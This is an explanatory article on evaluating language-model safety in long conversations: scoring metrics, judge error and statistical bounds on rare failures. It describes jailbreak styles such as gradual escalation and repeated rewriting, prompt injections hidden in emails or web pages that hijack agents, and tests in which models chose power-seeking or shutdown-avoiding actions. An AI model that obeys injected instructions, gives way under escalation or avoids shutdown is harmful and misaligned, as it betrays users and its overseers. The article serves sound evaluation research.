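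Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that 3 (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. If 325 independent responses each had that chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 95%. A constant failure rate is therefore enough to explain how a chatbot could pass almost every check on single responses and still fail the test as a whole. These figures don't rule out drift, because they don't include where in the conversations the three responses came.

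### Testing refusals at different depths

The evidence for drift is strongest outside safety. At the same turn, a model was worse at adding numbers when its history had been changed, and pressure from a user made some models break constraints that they could still recite. In both cases, the effect of the conversation's content was clearer than the effect of its length. GPT-5.4's nearly flat results in Kruthof's test, and the lack of any decline when users wrote "Continue.", are evidence against every model getting steadily worse with each turn. For harmful requests, repeated chances to give way could explain much of what Cisco and GAO found, but neither test was designed to separate that effect from drift.

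A better test would put the same harmful request at turn 1, turn 20 and turn 100 of otherwise harmless conversations, and sample the response many times at each position. Any difference between positions would come from the preceding text, since the request and the number of samples would be the same. Testers could repeat this with histories that contain earlier refusals, or a partial answer to a related request, to see which kinds make the model more likely to give way.

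Drift is hard to measure mainly because it takes so many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200 conversations at each position. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 at each position. The risk doubles in both cases, but drift is hardest to measure in the models that fail least often.

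## How should a whole conversation be scored?

A test of 100 long conversations can produce thousands of graded responses, which a tester has to reduce to a few scores. The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on which scores the tester chooses. Mistakes by the judge model also affect some scores more than others, and they matter more when one bad response is enough to fail a whole conversation.

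### Different summaries of the same test

Suppose a judge grades every response in four five-turn conversations, giving 0 for a refusal, 1 for partial help with a harmful request and 2 for full help.

| Conversation | Grades at turns 1 to 5 | Worst-turn score | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | turn 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 | turn 4 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none |

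If any grade above 0 counts as a failure, the per-response rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. Two of the four conversations contain a failure, so the trajectory failure rate is 50%. The worst-turn score gives each conversation the grade of its worst response, so C scores worse than B. If a response could only pass or fail, the average worst-turn score would equal the trajectory failure rate.

Conversation C would have the same worst-turn score if the model had given full help once instead of twice. That makes sense if the first answer contained everything someone needed to build a weapon, but less sense when harm builds up with each reply, as when a chatbot keeps encouraging a user's delusion.

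Another measure, conditional value at risk, is borrowed from finance and averages the scores of the worst few percent of trajectories. Suppose two models each have 100 conversations, graded from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely dangerous). The first model scores 1 in 50 conversations, the second scores 10 in five, and all the other conversations score 0. Both models average 0.5. The trajectory failure rate is 50% for the first and 5% for the second, so the second looks safer by that measure. The average of the worst 5% is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, which is a better guide to the harm they could do.

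This measure needs a graded scale, because with pass-or-fail grades the average of the worst 5% is just the trajectory failure rate divided by 5%, capped at 1. The measure also depends on very few conversations, only five in this example, so one badly wrong grade could change the result by up to 2 points.

### Succeeding every time

Some measures compare repeated attempts at one task instead of turns in one conversation. ASR@k is the share of cases that an adversary breaks within k attempts. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task. If success means refusing a harmful prompt, pass^k is the chance that the model refuses all k times, so pass^k and ASR@k add up to 1. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, which makes an unreliable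 model look good.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs the task n times, counts the successes c and computes

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded.

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. For k = 8, the estimate is C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, which they interpret as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent that really succeeded 80% of the time would manage eight successes in a row 0.8^8, or 16.8%, of the time. With ten trials and k = 8, the formula can only give four results:

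| Successes in 10 trials | Estimated pass^8 | Chance of this outcome if the true success rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% |

Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average exactly 16.8%, so the formula is right on average, though it is usually far off in any one test. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives estimates that vary less, but they average 28.7%, because overestimating the success rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

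Over hundreds of tasks, the τ-bench formula's random errors largely cancel out, but the simpler method's upward bias remains. This is a good reason to use the formula for a whole benchmark. For a single task, ten trials are too few for either method when k is 8.

Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem with 16 trials per task. They tested a customer-support agent with simulated customers with different personalities, such as impatient or anxious. When customers asked whether they could get a refund, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 trials (88% or 94%), depending on the personality, but its pass^8 was 23% or 50%. One extra failure cut pass^8 by more than half, so the apparent effect of personality on this task could easily be chance.

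### One bad turn fails the conversation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, scores multi-turn safety tests as whole conversations. Policy experts write a persona, goals and tactics for a simulated user, and another Claude model plays the user. The score is the percentage of conversations in which Claude Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout, or 100% minus the trajectory failure rate.

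| Subject | Single prompts answered safely, API | Conversations appropriate throughout, API | Conversations appropriate throughout, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% | 90% |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Election integrity | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The API results are for the model without a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, adds a system prompt that includes safety instructions.

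Stricter scoring explains only part of the gap between single prompts and conversations. If every turn about suicide had the single-prompt failure rate of 0.72%, independently of the others, a conversation would need about 51 turns to reach a 31% chance of failure. In the other two subjects, the model failed none of the single prompts, so repeated chances at that rate would produce no failures. The conversations must have been harder, which is plausible because the simulated users tried to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic uses a different rubric for each subject, so the table doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is safer on elections than on suicide.

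### Attempts and scenarios

For attacks on agents, Anthropic reports both attempts and scenarios. The attacks are prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An automated attacker made by Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 with thinking turned on:

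| | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Approximate number of successes | 45 of 8,000 | 15 of 2,800 |
| Scenarios expected to break if every attempt had the same chance | 27 of 40 | 9 of 14 |
| Scenarios that broke | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 |
| Successful attempts with added safeguards | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| Scenarios that broke with added safeguards | 4 of 40 | 1 of 14 |

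The two attempt rates are almost identical, but all of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. In coding, the successes were spread over a third of the scenarios.

The expected numbers assume a constant failure rate, using the growth formula 1 − (1 − p)^200, and should not be taken as forecasts. The attacker adapted and may have reused an approach that worked, so 15 successes could represent a single discovery. In the coding test, Gray Swan's attacker had practised on the scenarios against earlier models before facing Claude Opus 5, while the computer-use attacker was tuned directly on the test cases, so some of the difference between the columns could come from the attackers.

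The added safeguards are probes, which check incoming material for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. In coding, they cut successful attempts by about two thirds and broken scenarios from 13 to 4. In computer use, they halved the success rate per attempt, but the one weak scenario still broke. A developer who looked only at the per-attempt rate would see a clear improvement in computer use, even though an attacker with 200 tries would still succeed.

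Scenario counts can be misleading too. When Anthropic added probes to its Claude Mythos 5 model, the success rate in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't create three new weaknesses. A scenario that breaks about once in 200 attempts will break in some tests and not in others, so a small change in the count may be due to chance.

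In a browser test with 129 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 3.70% of attempts and against Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.93%, with thinking on and no added safeguards. The rate for Opus 5 was about four times as high, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded was much closer, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded against either model.

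Evaluators can report ASR@k for several values of k instead of choosing between one attempt and many. In another prompt-injection test, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.2% after one attempt to 2.0% after 15, and the rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% to 20.0%. If every attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, its rate after 15 attempts would have been about 38%. The smaller rise suggests that Sol was much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

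### Grading single replies in long conversations

A test can use long conversations without scoring them as wholes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a metric called not_unsafe, for which a judge model checks whether the tested model's output is unsafe under OpenAI's policies. One test set consists of multi-turn conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use. However, OpenAI describes the judge as grading "completions", meaning single model outputs, and doesn't specify whether it grades every reply in a conversation or only the last.

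If the judge grades every reply, not_unsafe is 100% minus the per-response failure rate, and the share of conversations with a failure could be much higher than that rate. If the judge grades only the last reply, not_unsafe measures how the model responds after a long history. This is useful for studying drift, but it misses any earlier failure. Neither version is comparable with Anthropic's share of conversations that were appropriate throughout.

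The same document shows how much the unit matters for factual errors. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5's fast model had a 26% lower share of factual claims with an error, but 44% fewer responses with at least one major error. Part of the difference arises because the figure for claims includes minor errors. Still, someone who wants to know how often a reply will seriously mislead them needs the figure for responses.

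### How bad was the worst turn?

A pass-or-fail score counts a vague hint and a full set of instructions as the same failure. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each response one of five labels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response. It then gives each run of up to ten turns the label of its most compliant response.

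They report two success rates from these labels. "Hard" ASR counts only runs with full compliance, and "soft" ASR also counts runs whose worst response was partial compliance. Averaged across six models and 200 harmful goals, the results were:

| Style of attack | Hard ASR | Soft ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 28.5% | 72.6% |
| High-pressure rhetoric from the first turn | 27.5% | 36.2% |
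| Repeated rewriting of a single prompt | 74.8% | 92.9% |

Gradual escalation and high-pressure rhetoric looked equally effective by hard ASR, but escalation was twice as effective by soft ASR. Reporting only one of these rates would hide either the partial help or the difference in severity. For comparison, direct requests with no attack had a hard ASR of 3.1% and a soft ASR of 4.4%.

The judge in MUSE sees the harmful goal and one response, but not the earlier turns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss harm that only appears when responses are put together. Suppose a user asks for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. Every response might pass, so the worst-turn score would also be a pass, even though the user now has the whole procedure. Catching this requires a judge that reads the entire conversation.

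### Counting the turns before a failure

Time to first failure is useful when conversations differ in length, but it is hard to average because some conversations never fail. Suppose one model fails in 10 of 100 conversations, always at turn 2, and another fails in 60 of 100, always at turn 8. Averaging over only the failed conversations makes the second model look better, because it lasted four times as long in them, even though it failed six times as often.

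Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether switching between text, images and other formats made an attack more effective. Among runs that ended in full compliance, gradual escalation succeeded sooner with format switching on all six models. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average fell from 5.8 turns to 4.5. But when they included the runs that never succeeded, they found no evidence that switching led to earlier or more frequent success.

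They handled runs that ended without a failure using Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for patients who are still alive when a study ends. At each turn, the method divides the number of failures by the number of conversations that have reached that turn without one. This estimates the hazard, which is then used to estimate the share of conversations still without a failure. A conversation that ends at turn 10 without a failure counts as having lasted at least ten turns, so it is neither dropped nor recorded as a failure.

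MUSE ends each run the first time the model fully complies. This works for measuring time to first failure, but readers can't tell from the records whether the model would have recovered or given more harmful help afterwards.

### False alarms in clean conversations

Under worst-turn scoring, false alarms add up over turns just as they do over repeated attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response has about a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 such responses. It would therefore fail about 39.5% of clean 50-turn conversations. Keeping that share below 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per response.

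False alarms also hide differences between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the true and measured rates for single responses:

measured rate = (share of real failures caught) × α + (false alarm rate) × (1 − α),

where α is the true failure rate. For a judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the results over 50 independent turns would be:

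| True failure rate per turn | Conversations with a real failure | Conversations that the judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 42% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 61.5% |

A tester could easily mistake a model that fails in one conversation out of 20 for one that never fails. If the judge's error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false alarm rate).

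For the middle row, the measured rate per turn is 1.089%, and the formula correctly gives a true failure rate of 0.1%. But if the false alarm rate were 1.05% instead of 1%, the true failure rate would be only about 0.04%. The correction is therefore sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate when real failures are much rarer than false alarms.

Judges can be far worse than this in tests that make many attempts at each request. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (about 22%) of them harmful, though the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. In MUSE, people agreed with 58% of the judge's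 full-compliance labels, but much of the disagreement was over whether help was full or partial.

### Reducing the damage from judge errors

The most direct remedy is for people to read the flagged responses. In 1,000 clean conversations of 50 turns, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 500 of 50,000 responses. Reading that many is manageable and would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not catch failures the judge missed.

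A second judge can also check the flagged responses. If each judge has a 1% false alarm rate and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag the same response only 0.01% of the time, and about 0.5% of clean 50-turn conversations will fail. Requiring agreement would also lower the share of real failures caught from 90% to 81%. In practice, false alarms would probably fall by less, because both judges may misread the same kind of strange or garbled response.

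Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that people confirm. This works when each request has one response, but can overcorrect when ASR counts requests with at least one success. If 22% of flags are real and independent of one another, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of containing a real failure, while a request with ten has a 92% chance. They also suggest collecting several flagged responses per request before counting it as broken, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real failure. However, the flags may all come from the same misunderstanding by the judge, and the rule could miss a model that really fails only once.

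They also released a set of requests on which judges are more reliable. The set makes comparisons cleaner but may leave out borderline requests on which models are also less consistent.

Grading a whole conversation at once reduces the number of decisions from 50 to one, so false alarms no longer accumulate turn by turn. But the judge may then miss one bad reply in a long transcript. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the complete scoring procedure, because accuracy on single responses doesn't carry over to scores based on the worst of many. For conversations, this means having people grade a sample of whole transcripts, including some that the judge passed.

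### Why published success rates disagree

A published attack success rate (ASR) can change by more than 10 percentage points even when the model and the attack stay the same. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four kinds of attack on five open models. They first counted an attack as successful if the judge returned one harmful verdict, then required ten harmful verdicts in a row. The stricter rule lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, both rules gave the same result, so the drop came from randomness in the judge.

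Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction calls this 54-point change an increase, which contradicts its results.) The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the sample may have been small. The paper mentions 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, but the measured rates it quotes are all multiples of 2%, which is what ten prompts with five runs each would produce. With 50 runs, a rate of 86% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 93%, and running the same few prompts repeatedly adds further uncertainty.

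Asking for ten verdicts on one response filters out noise in the judging. Generating ten new responses and requiring all of them to be harmful would miss occasional compliance, because an attack that works once in ten attempts would almost always score as a failure.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translated requests into less common languages. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a judge model scored responses for specific and convincing help. On one model, 31 of 50 selected responses had only translated the request back into English. Changing the number of attempts allowed could also reverse a ranking. One attack at first led another by 64% to 32%. It fell behind by 16% to 66% after the researchers cut its search from up to 25 responses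 to five and gave the other attack five responses instead of one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% from a single response. They also sampled 50 responses to each of a set of ordinary harmful prompts, at a high temperature and without any attack, and 83% of the prompts drew at least one response that counted as harmful. The best attack in another study of the same model had scored 88%, although with a different judge. An attack's success rate should therefore be compared with the rate from asking the same number of times without the attack.

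### Choosing what to report

The right score depends on how the harm occurs. If one response can do serious damage, the trajectory failure rate at a stated number of turns is more informative than the per-response rate. A severity scale also helps separate hints from full instructions. If users can keep retrying, ASR@k at several values of k is a better score. For an agent that repeats a routine task, pass^k measures what customers experience, as long as the number of trials is well above k.

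An average can discard information that a tester has already collected. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times, and reports that the model refused 89% of the time. It may have complied with about seven requests every time, or with every request roughly once in ten tries. Reporting how many requests it refused all ten times would distinguish these cases without any new tests.

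Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct a mismatched comparison afterwards unless the original study kept very detailed records. MUSE keeps every prompt, response and label in order. With these records, other researchers can apply a stricter definition of failure or compare runs after the same number of turns, which they couldn't do with only a published trajectory failure rate.

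## Can rare failures be predicted before release?

A company can test a model on thousands of prompts before release, but users will soon send it millions, so a failure that matters at that scale may never appear in the test. Researchers have tried to predict such failures by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing one, by making failures artificially common, and by putting statistical bounds on failures across whole conversations.

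### What a clean test proves

If a tester sees no failures in n independent samples, the highest failure rate p that would still give this result 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 samples can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

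A clean test also can't show that a model is unsafe, because its lower bound on the failure rate is zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) get a better lower bound by using the probabilities that a model gives to each token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response. If a tester finds one harmful response to a prompt with probability 0.0002 and another with probability 0.0001, the model's failure rate on that prompt is at least 0.0003.

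The sum is a valid lower bound however the tester found the responses, so the search can use shortcuts that aren't guaranteed to work. Nazeri and colleagues push the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful text so that the search finds likely failures sooner. They stop following a response as soon as the judge labels its opening harmful, assuming that nothing the model writes afterwards could make it harmless. The bound needs no confidence level, but it covers only one prompt, and a low value might mean either that the model is safe or that the search was poor.

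### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Two prompts can both draw a refusal even if the model would comply with one once in 100 tries and with the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single response to the prompt shows the behaviour in question.

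For n prompts with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n, they define three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest of the probabilities. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if users send each prompt once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

The measures can differ widely, as in these two invented sets of 10,000 prompts:

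| | Every prompt at 1 in 10,000 | One prompt at 63%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold of 50%) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

A developer could fix the weakness in the right column by dealing with one prompt. A failure is just as likely in the left column, but there is no dangerous prompt to find.

To forecast the highest probabilities in a larger set of prompts, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score:

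ψ = −log(−log p).

The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, 0.4 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. It can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. They then assume that, among the highest scores,

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the straight line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel distribution. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n.

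Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line puts the top 1% at a probability of 10^(−6) and the top 0.1% at 10^(−4). With this score, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is therefore about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. A test that took one response from each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures.

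### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The four models they tested, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. For each prompt, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many responses.

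They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler log-normal method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The result is not evidence against Biroli's log-normal model of repeated attempts, because Biroli assumed a bell curve for the logarithm of p, while the simpler method assumes one for ψ.

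The researchers also measured average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten and an error of 2 a factor of 100:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses may be harmless, because confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion wouldn't change any decision. The average absolute difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was below two percentage points. Still, a developer wouldn't know in advance which forecasts were far off.

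The probability of one fixed sentence is also a crude measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

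The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary business and medical assistants, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. The researchers acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

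SABER, described earlier, forecasts what happens when the same prompts are tried more times, whereas this method forecasts what happens when new ones are sent. Both have a limited range. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

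### Learning from an unsafe copy

Measuring elicitation probabilities by ordinary sampling is expensive when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. The technique is called importance sampling. For k responses x_1 to x_k from the unsafe copy, the estimated failure rate of the real model is

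(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, P is the real model's probability of writing that response, and Q is the unsafe copy's.

Suppose the real model gives harmful responses once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe copy gives them once in ten, with each harmful response 1,000 times as likely as in the real model. In 500 samples from the copy, a tester would expect 50 harmful responses. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

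Angell and colleagues make the copy by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then adding the average difference to that activity while the model writes. If this changes the model too much, a few responses get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. To limit the change, they blend the copy's token probabilities with the real model's, or let the copy write only the first few tokens before the real model takes over. They choose the settings with an automatic search on 10% of the prompts.

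The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, across five open models and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. Testing each request only once can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 ordinary samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

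With so many samples, even rare judge errors could matter, but the Olmo result limits how common they could be. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate much above 1 in 50,000 samples would have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests flagged for Olmo. At 1 in 50,000, false alarms would explain less than a quarter of Llama's 74.0%.

The method's drawback is that it gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound, as Nazeri and colleagues point out. The estimate is correct on average, but if the unsafe copy hardly ever writes a kind of harmful response that the real model does write, most tests will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. Angell and colleagues also report some rates as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm.

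Because their estimates took less compute, they could compare many wordings of the same request. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to get around safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous paraphrase. A precise failure rate for one wording may therefore be a very poor predictor of the rate for another.

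Angell and colleagues argue that estimates for many prompts can still predict the worst case among unseen ones. Their predictions from 30% of the paraphrases matched the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had paraphrases in the smaller one. The result shows that the method can predict responses to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting responses to new requests.

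The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have and most outside testers don't. The experiments also covered only single-turn prompts and models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to conversations by adding a simulated user and multiplying the probability ratios from every turn. The product would usually vary more with each added turn, so long conversations could need many more samples.

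### Putting bounds on whole conversations

Treating a whole conversation as a single sample can avoid the need to model each turn. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* with a framework called C3LLM. They took 68 harmful goals in cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons, and had language models write 100 related but less harmful questions for each goal. They then linked questions with similar meanings into a network.

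C3LLM generates a conversation by moving through this network at random. This is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, here the current question and the questions already used. One version picks any unused question and sometimes adds text designed to weaken safeguards. Another moves only between linked questions, and a variant of it always ends near the harmful goal. An adaptive version tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

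For each goal and version, the researchers sampled 50 conversations of five turns. A judge model marked a conversation as a failure if any response revealed the harmful information, and a standard formula turned the number of failures into a 95% confidence interval. Turns can influence one another in any way without spoiling the interval, because only the conversations have to be independent. These are the median intervals for cybercrime:

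| How C3LLM chose the questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, some with added attack text | 3–21% | 72–94% | 0–7% |
| Linked questions | 12–37% | 47–75% | 0–11% |
| Linked questions, ending near the goal | 20–47% | 54–81% | 0–11% |
| Adapting to refusals | 20–47% | 54–81% | 0–7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looked safest against random questions, while DeepSeek-R1 did worst against them. A developer who tested with only one of these versions could badly misjudge a model, even though every interval was calculated correctly.

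Fifty conversations are enough to reveal DeepSeek-R1's weakness, but far too few to show that a model rarely fails. If a model has no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 7.1%. (The rule of three would give 6%, but it is one-sided and C3LLM's interval is two-sided.) Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 370 conversations without a failure for each goal and version, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require about 37,000.

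### Building a guarantee turn by turn

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to use bounds on the safety of individual turns to derive a lower bound on the chance that a whole conversation is safe. The simplest such bound for k turns is p^k, where p is the lowest chance that a turn is safe, whatever came before. If p is 95%, the bound for 20 turns is about 36%.

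To improve on this, they group conversations into "modes", clusters of similar text that may roughly correspond to topics. Staying in a mode may be safer than moving to another, so they bound the two kinds of turn separately. In one example, 17 turns stay in the same mode, with a 98% chance of safety each, and three change mode, with a 70% chance each. The lower bound on the chance that all 20 turns are safe is then 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 24%. Using the 70% rate for every turn would give less than 0.1%.

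The improvement depends on the conversation rarely changing mode. That may hold for a user who sticks to one subject, but an adversary can change the subject at every turn.

Liu and colleagues also propose a property called safety persistence, which holds if a turn has a probability of at least β of staying safe and keeping most of its distance from unsafe territory. Every turn that meets both conditions is safe, so β can't be larger than p, the case in which they argue that β^k improves on p^k. In their test of Llama 2, they estimated β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, a small difference that probably comes from estimating the two in different ways.

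The formal guarantee also covers only an adversary who makes up to five single-character edits to a set message, not one who rewrites a request or escalates gradually. When Liu and colleagues tested gradual escalation, the observed safety rates stayed above the bounds. GPT-4o remained safe in 78% of five-turn conversations, against a bound of 55%, and 62% of ten-turn conversations, against a bound of 32%. This is weak evidence for the bounds, since the observed rates would also have exceeded a bound of zero.

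The test used 100 samples per mode, far too few to certify that a model fails no more than once in 10,000 conversations. Even if no sample failed, the rule of three would show only that each turn is at least 97% safe, with 95% confidence. Over 20 turns, that lower bound falls to about 55%.

### Warnings from the early turns

A developer can also try to predict a failure during the conversation. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, built RECAST, a system that reads the conversation after each turn. It estimates the probability that the first failure will come one, two, three or more than three turns later. If the combined probability for the next three turns passes a threshold, it gives a warning.

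RECAST predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. It added only about 48 milliseconds per turn. Coverage was lowest for chemical and biological harm, at 77.1%, where a missed failure could do the most harm.

False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues trained RECAST on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. If only one conversation in 1,000 were heading for a failure, the same rates would give about 883 correct warnings and 123,000 false ones per million conversations. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the harmless training conversations included deliberately difficult ones about sensitive subjects. It could also be higher if many conversations are long, because the false alarm rate reached 19.3% in those of eight turns or more.

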